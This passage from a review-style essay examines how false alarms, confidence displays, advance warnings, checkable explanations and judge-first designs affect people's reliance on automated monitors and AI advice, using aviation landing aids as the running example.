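where p is the share of outputs that are faulty, r is the share of faults the monitor catches and f is its false-alarm rate. Catching every fault would barely help, since it would raise the share only to 2.0%. To make half of the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.09%.

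They could partly solve this by raising an alarm only when two monitors agree. If both monitors have the rates above and err independently, together they catch 81% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and about 24% of their alarms are real. However, they miss 19% of faults instead of 10%. Monitors that read the same image rarely err independently, so the real gain would be smaller.

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth obeying. The single monitor raises about 56 false alarms for each real one, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than 56 times the harm of a needless response. A crash is far more than 56 times as harmful as a go-around. But people who have heard dozens of false alarms may not act on the next one.

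### What false alarms do to attention

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. They asked 32 students to hold a drifting target steady with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 scored trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group worked without an aid, while the others each had an aid that gave spoken alerts and was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

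| Aid | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Response time, all trials | Response time after a real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a real alarm as those with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still agreed with 35% of the false alarms. Students whose aid was prone to misses responded to its alarms at once and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

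False alarms also changed what students did while the aid was silent. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the aid raised an alarm. Yet their tracking error before any alarm averaged 243, compared with at most 131 for students with a perfect aid or no aid. Students whose aid was prone to misses averaged 182, which was not significantly different from 243. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the aid as error-prone in general. In at least one other experiment, misses also made people less willing to act on alarms.

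Of the worst aid's 72 alarms, 40 (56%) were real, compared with the 2% calculated above. Each group had only about eight people, and failures occurred about once a minute, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a cockpit where alarms are rare.

People's opinions of individual errors may not predict this kind of damage. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that danger strongly affected how people rated the AI's misses, so the researchers expected milder ratings for false alarms. Yet false alarms may harm an operator who works with the system all day more than misses do.

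Explaining why an automated aid makes mistakes can restore trust in it, but that trust may be undeserved. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Knowing this made them trust the aid and rely on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. A message such as "reflections can cause false alarms" might therefore lead a pilot to keep relying on a bad monitor.

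Operators may also switch off a monitor that keeps getting things wrong. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed a similar choice in two trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, an AI could answer before the humans did, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. The researchers estimated that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, but only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. Muting stopped the AI from answering on its own, but the team could still see its suggestions in the other part of the game. A cockpit could let a pilot silence a monitor's sound and keep its reading on the display.

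### Showing how sure the system is

Knowing that a system is right 95% of the time doesn't help a pilot tell when it is wrong. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had thirty instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, and the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

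The pilots with live confidence information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. This result is the most relevant here for a landing monitor because the participants were pilots flying approaches and the researchers counted stalls, not just agreement with the advice.

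A display like this should help only if its figure tends to be low when the system is wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested displays on errors where the figure was low and on errors where it was high. In the study, 272 people recruited online judged whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups received advice from an AI model that was right in 80% of the cases. One group saw only the model's verdict, and another also saw its overall accuracy. A third saw the model's confidence in each verdict. The fourth saw its accuracy on similar individuals, which came from a decision tree that the researchers had trained on the model's right and wrong answers. The researchers selected the model's eight errors so that its confidence and its accuracy on similar individuals were both low for four of them and both misleadingly high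 for the other four.

The last three columns of the table show the odds that people followed the AI, relative to the group that saw only the verdict.

| Shown with the verdict | Correct decisions | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
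| Accuracy on similar individuals | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

To illustrate the odds, suppose people who see only the verdict follow it 70% of the time when it is wrong. Adding the confidence figure would lower that to about 59% for errors with a low figure and raise it to about 87% for errors with a high one. Over all eight errors, neither display significantly changed how often people followed the AI. Both helped people accept more of the correct verdicts, which reduced under-reliance. But they mostly reduced over-reliance on some errors while increasing it on others.

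The gain in accuracy was also modest, since people without AI got 78.0% right. Behzad and colleagues conclude that the figure for similar individuals calibrated trust slightly better than the confidence figure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If a landing aid reported high confidence while lining the aircraft up with a taxiway instead of a runway, a live display of that confidence would make the pilot more likely to follow the aid.

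### Warning people in advance

Developers can also describe a system's weak spots before anyone uses it, which takes no time during the task. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK, who each rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin images. For each image, participants saw a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score. The reliability score measured how familiar the image was to the network, using a nearest-neighbour check on its activations much like the monitors described earlier. Each participant received one of five introductions, one of which showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer.

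This warning had a small effect. People who received it rated their trust in individual assessments differently from people who saw no examples, but the choice of introduction explained only about 5% of the variation in these ratings. On a 30-question trust scale, the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for factors such as how readily people trusted AI initially. They also compared the case-by-case trust ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance, and the warning made a significant difference in three of the six comparisons. Completion times differed only slightly and inconsistently between the groups.

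Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Some of that effect may be arithmetic, because someone who rates their trust at 70% every time is 3 points off if the AI got 11 of the 15 cases right and 17 points off if it got 8 right, even if they learned nothing from the cases. They also found no evidence that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants didn't have to accept or reject the AI's advice, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have reduced over-reliance.

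### Explanations people can check

In the other part of the trivia game, teams first agreed on their own answer to a question. They then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and chose a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, the teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% for their first answers to 81.7% for their final ones. Gor and colleagues report an over-reliance rate of 1.7%, for teams that switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one. The under-reliance rate, for teams that started out wrong and didn't adopt a correct AI answer, was 3.9%.

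Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, an AI with 95% confidence agreed with the team's answer, while another with 80% confidence gave a different one. The team switched to the second answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the text of the question. Decisions based on the confidence figures were right only 52% of the time, because the figures weren't comparable between systems.

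The effect of the citations is not certain, because the researchers didn't vary the explanations at random and the systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways too. One team member, who coded the recordings, attributed only 4.4% of revised answers to an explanation and 54.8% to agreement between the AIs. Players favored explanations that contained quotations, but the best predictor of a correct answer was an explanation that showed an understanding of the question. Grounding in evidence, however, was among the best predictors of both the players' choices and the correct answers.

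A pilot can check the explanation "runway markings not visible" by looking out of the window, but has no way to check "activations 4.5 standard deviations from normal", which may be just as true.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The trivia teams always answered before they saw the AI's suggestions, so their results don't show how much answering first helped. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think a case through, such as having them commit to their own judgement before the advice appears. These features significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing people explanations.

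They improved people's performance in the experiment, but people trusted and liked the system less. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more, so an employer can't expect the same gain from every operator.

People who make their own judgement before consulting an AI can still make a wrong final decision. When one of the two AIs agreed with a trivia team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. People in the drone study also judged first, and many abandoned a correct judgement after talking to the language model.

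The method also takes time. A radiologist can read a scan before opening the AI's result, and a plant operator can write down a suspected cause before reading the monitor's explanation. A pilot on final approach has no time for this, so in aviation the method is probably better suited to training.

### Why the results are hard to compare

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how people acted on right and wrong advice. Cognitive forcing and second opinions helped people rely on AI appropriately, while showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect. The uncertainty result seems to conflict with the icing experiment. The income experiment suggests one way both could be true, since its confidence display strongly changed how people responded to particular errors but not how many errors they followed overall. Twenty of the 22 experiments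 used novices and seven used a simulated AI, so they may be weak evidence about trained pilots.

People's behaviour can change without a matching change in their questionnaire answers, even within one experiment. In the income experiment, the displays changed what people did, but the groups' answers to questions about the AI, including how much they trusted it, did not differ significantly. In the skin experiment, ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants may hardly have distinguished between them. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, while others may have to rely on a system they don't trust.

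Measures of behaviour differ as well. Ten of the 22 experiments counted any case where a person ended up following wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten used the drone study's two measures, which cover only cases where either the person's first judgement or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

The choice makes a large difference in the trivia game. The over-reliance rate of 1.7% counts only the times a team gave up a correct answer. But in about half of all decisions, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in it. Teams then adopted an AI answer 96% of the time, and the AI was wrong in about a quarter of these cases, so they followed wrong advice in roughly 13% of all decisions. The larger figure may matter more to a monitor's designer, because operators most need help when they can't judge the output themselves.

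### Is trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that designers apply trust calibration to problems far beyond those it suits. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust matched the tool's accuracy, but the decision still turned out badly. The tool's advice also left out the options of waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced.

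Benk and Sokol object that trust calibration assumes that somebody knows the correct answer, that the answer stays the same, and that the person's goals and options are already settled. They accept that calibrating trust is useful for well-defined problems, where these assumptions hold. In many medical, legal or financial decisions, the hard part is working out what the options and goals are. They argue that a proposal by Guo and others to measure reliance with statistical decision theory makes the same assumptions. They also admit that their alternative, judging the quality of the decision process, is difficult. Few people would call the hiker's choice a success, even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

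Instead of measuring trust, researchers can count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, an approach already described in the April review by Raees and Papangelis. This avoids the problems with questionnaires but doesn't meet the deeper objection, because the count also requires a known correct answer.

Engineers can often establish after a flight whether the displayed position was right, so they can measure whether the pilot relied on it appropriately. Scoring what the pilot does next is harder. Suppose a runtime monitor correctly warns that fog has made the position unreliable, but the aircraft is low on fuel and the weather is worse at the nearest alternative airport. If the pilot believes the alarm, abandons the landing and runs out of fuel, a test that checks only whether pilots respond to correct alarms would count this as a success.
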